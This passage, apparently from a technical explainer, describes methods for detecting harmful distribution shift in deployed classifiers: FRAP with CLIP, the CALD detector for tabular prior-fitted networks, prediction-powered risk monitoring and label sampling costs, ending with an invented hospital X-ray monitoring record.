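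1. Convert CLIP's similarity scores for the class names into probabilities, with a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the classifier's own probabilities. Closeness here means a low Jensen–Shannon divergence over the deployment images.
2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score the image by Σ_y (classifier's probability for y) × (averaged probability for y). If the averaged probabilities were the correct label, this would be the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer.
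4. Set a threshold on labelled reference data, as with thresholded confidence, and count the deployment images above it.

The method assumes covariate shift and an outside model that knows the subject. The comparison covered 18 groups of test sets and included all four approaches. The table shows a selection, with average errors in points:

| Test images | Reweighting | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | FRAP with CLIP |
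|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 6.9 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 25.1 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 11.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, new photographs | 7.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 11.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Satellite images | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| All 18 groups | 13.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 6.5 |

FRAP had the lowest average error but was the best method on only six of the 18 groups. A method based on optimal transport came close, at 6.7 points. On handwritten digits, FRAP did far worse than plain average confidence.

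CLIP's predictions account for only part of FRAP's accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than thresholded confidence. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points. For chest X-rays, a hospital would probably need an outside model trained on medical data, and would have to check that this model wasn't trained on the same data as the classifier.

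### The limit these methods share

None of these estimates can work under arbitrary concept shift. They use only old labelled data, new inputs and model outputs on those inputs. If only the labelling rule changes, all three stay the same, and so does the estimate. Every method above would miss the collapse in accuracy when the classes in the two-axis example swap places.

A foundation model does not remove this limit. Its training data may show what pneumonia usually looks like, but not that radiologists at one hospital now use a stricter definition. In the MOVAL paper, Li and colleagues write that accuracy cannot be determined from unlabelled data without assumptions about how those data relate to the labelled data. They recommend labelling a small sample when a shift may have changed the relation between confidence and correctness.

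### A detector aimed at harm

A monitor could raise an alarm when a shift is likely to be harmful, without having to estimate accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues built such a detector, CALD, for prior-fitted networks (PFNs). These models learn to make predictions from tables by training on millions of synthetic datasets. A user supplies a labelled table as context, and the PFN predicts labels for new rows without further training.

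CALD briefly trains the PFN to contradict itself:

1. Set aside some labelled reference records, called the anchor set.
2. Take a batch of 128 unlabelled records and save the PFN's predictions for them.
3. Adjust the PFN's final layers for 50 steps, with two goals: predict the anchor labels correctly, and give low probability to the saved predictions.
4. Record the loss on the anchor set, which is the average of −ln(probability of the correct label). Then restore the original model.

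Doing this for 50 batches of ordinary data gives the normal range of anchor losses. CALD raises an alarm if a new batch's loss is in the lowest 5% of that range.

A low loss is the warning sign. When a batch resembles the reference data, the model processes both in much the same way, so training it to contradict its predictions on the batch also damages its predictions on the anchor set. When the batch is unfamiliar and the model's predictions on it are uncertain, contradicting them does little damage on the anchor set, and the anchor loss can fall.

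Seven of the 14 test datasets were ordinary tables on subjects such as income, credit and heart disease. The other seven consisted of features computed by image and text models. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. This is the smallest drop they could reliably distinguish from chance with 1,280 records, and it matches the standard formula √( ln(1/0.05) / 1,280 ). Because the threshold reflects what they could detect rather than what matters in practice, a bank-marketing dataset with a loss of 4.4 points counts as benign.

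The results varied with the PFN, of which there were two, TabPFN and TabICL:

| Dataset | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct result, TabPFN | Correct result, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon reviews | 1.5 | 92% | 87% |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 0% | 76% |
| Income across the US | 3.1 | 98% | 42% |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 2% | 0% |
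| Celebrity photographs | 4.5 | 27% | 97% |
| Online comments | 7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Tumour slides | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Pictures in new styles | 27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

A correct method should raise no alarm on the first seven datasets and an alarm on the rest. With TabICL, CALD detected nearly all the harmful shifts but also raised an alarm on almost every batch of the diabetes and bank data.

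Averaging the published figures over the datasets shows how CALD compares with simpler signals:

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL was clearly better than MMD, but its advantage over using the model's confidence came entirely from the Adult income data. On the other six benign datasets, using confidence correctly raised no alarm 52% of the time, compared with 50% for CALD.

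Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss falls under sufficiently severe shifts, but the proof's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. The conflict between the two goals did weaken on nine of those ten, as the theory predicts. In a simulation, harmless shifts of 2.1 standard deviations or more also set off the detector. The researchers explain that CALD reacts to changes anywhere in the inputs, not only among the model's errors. Pure label shift and concept shift are outside its scope.

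With 50 calibration batches and a 5% level, the chance of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is guaranteed to be at most about 7%, but only if the settings are fixed in advance. In the main experiments, the learning rate was chosen with the help of known shifted data. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

### Monitoring with a few labels

A few correct labels remove the need for most of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with many labels guessed by another model. At each time step, the estimated error rate is

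η × (apparent error on unlabelled examples) + (true error on labelled examples) − η × (apparent error on the same labelled examples)

The apparent error is the classifier's error rate measured against the guessed labels, and η controls how much the estimate relies on those labels. Suppose η is 1 and the apparent error is 12% on the unlabelled X-rays. On the labelled X-rays, the apparent error is 11% but the true error is 9%, so the guessed labels overstate the error by 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points from 12% gives an estimate of 10%.

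This estimate is right on average, however bad the guesses are, if η depends only on earlier data and the labelled examples are a random sample. Good guesses make it less noisy. It also works under concept shift because it uses true labels from deployment.

The monitor averages these estimates over all time steps so far and computes a lower bound on the true average error rate. It raises an alarm when

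lower bound on average error in deployment > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so users can check it after every step. If the average error never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. In most of the experiments that sum was 25%, which many hospitals would find too high. Lowering it would delay the alarms.

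Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. In a test with gradually increasing noise on CIFAR-10 images, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for one that used only the labelled examples. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a question-answering model, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the monitor that used only labels raised an alarm at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 supplying the guesses, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 450.

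Using the long-run average can delay the alarm. Suppose the error rate stays at its original level for 1,000 steps and then rises by 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, another 1,000 steps must pass before the average even reaches the limit. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### The cost of a direct check

The most direct test is to label a random sample of deployment examples and count the errors. Suppose a classifier's accuracy was 97%, and a hospital wants to know whether it has dropped by 5 points. The binomial distribution gives the cost:

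| Labelled X-rays | Alarm if at least this many are wrong | Chance of a false alarm at 97% | Chance of an alarm at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 8 | 4.3% | 82% |
| 175 | 10 | 3.9% | 90% |

So 130 to 175 labels are enough, even if the labelling rule has changed. These figures assume the original 97% accuracy is known exactly. If it was estimated from a test set no larger than the new sample, each set needs about 260 labelled images for an 80% chance of detection.

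The number is low because errors are rare at 97% accuracy, so the error count varies little by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues mention as one way to bound the original error rate, doesn't account for this and would need about 600 labels to bring its 95% margin down to 5 points.

Repeated checks need a stricter rule. A hospital that labels 130 X-rays every month has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. It could label a fresh sample after each alarm and act only if both samples fail the check. This would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2% per check, but the chance of detecting a 5-point drop would also fall to 68%.

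The sample has to be random. If doctors label only the X-rays that look difficult, the estimated error rate will be too high. Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on rare classes, since a disease that appears in one X-ray in ten would contribute only about 13 of the 130.

### Window size and delay

Monitors that compare distributions also need time to collect data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial images and tested them on others. Accuracy on one of the other collections fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer.

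They then compared features from the shifted images with reference features, in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Detection generally improved as the windows grew. With ResNet-18 features, the Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, whereas a test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger windows. The detection rate is measured only on shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

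Judging each image separately avoids the wait but works much worse. Six detectors of this kind, set to catch 95% of the shifted images, would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

The total delay is the time to fill the window plus the time to run the test. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the second part, because the first depends on how fast images arrive. A slow test could be a serious problem for a drone that has to react within milliseconds. But a hospital that takes 40 X-rays a day would wait 1.6 days to fill a window of 64 and just over three days to collect 130 for labelling, so the speed of the test would hardly matter.

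### A monitoring record

A hospital can combine these checks in one record. The invented example below is for a classifier whose original accuracy was 97%. Each month, the hospital compares 500 new X-rays with the reference data and labels a random 130 of them. It measures the feature KL after resampling the reference data to match the estimated class frequencies, as in the diagnosis of prevalence and scanner shifts. KL values up to 0.05 are normal when nothing has changed.

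| Month | Label KL (nats) | Feature KL (nats) | Estimated accuracy | Errors in 130 labelled X-rays | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.00 | 0.02 | 97% | 4 | none |
| February | 0.30 | 0.03 | 97% | 3 | recalibrate the probabilities for the new class frequencies |
| March | 0.01 | 2.1 | 96% | 5 | keep the classifier and find out what changed in the images |
| April | 0.02 | 2.4 | 90% | 14 | stop relying on the classifier and repair the scanner or retrain |
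| May | 0.01 | 0.02 | 97% | 13 | have experts review the labels |

An alarm on feature KL would not have distinguished March from April, although the classifier was still working well in March. The estimated accuracy does distinguish the two months, and the label check supports the estimate. The MOVAL paper also suggests a manual review if different confidence scores give conflicting estimates or if the estimated class frequencies move far from the original ones. The second condition would have prompted a review in February.

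In May, every measure that works without labels is back to normal, but the classifier disagrees with the labels on 13 of the 130 X-rays. The table has no column for KL(y|x) because it can't be estimated from unlabelled images, and 130 labels are too few to estimate it well. The experts should start with the 13 disputed X-rays. If they agree with the classifier, the new labels are probably wrong, and retraining on them would make the classifier worse.
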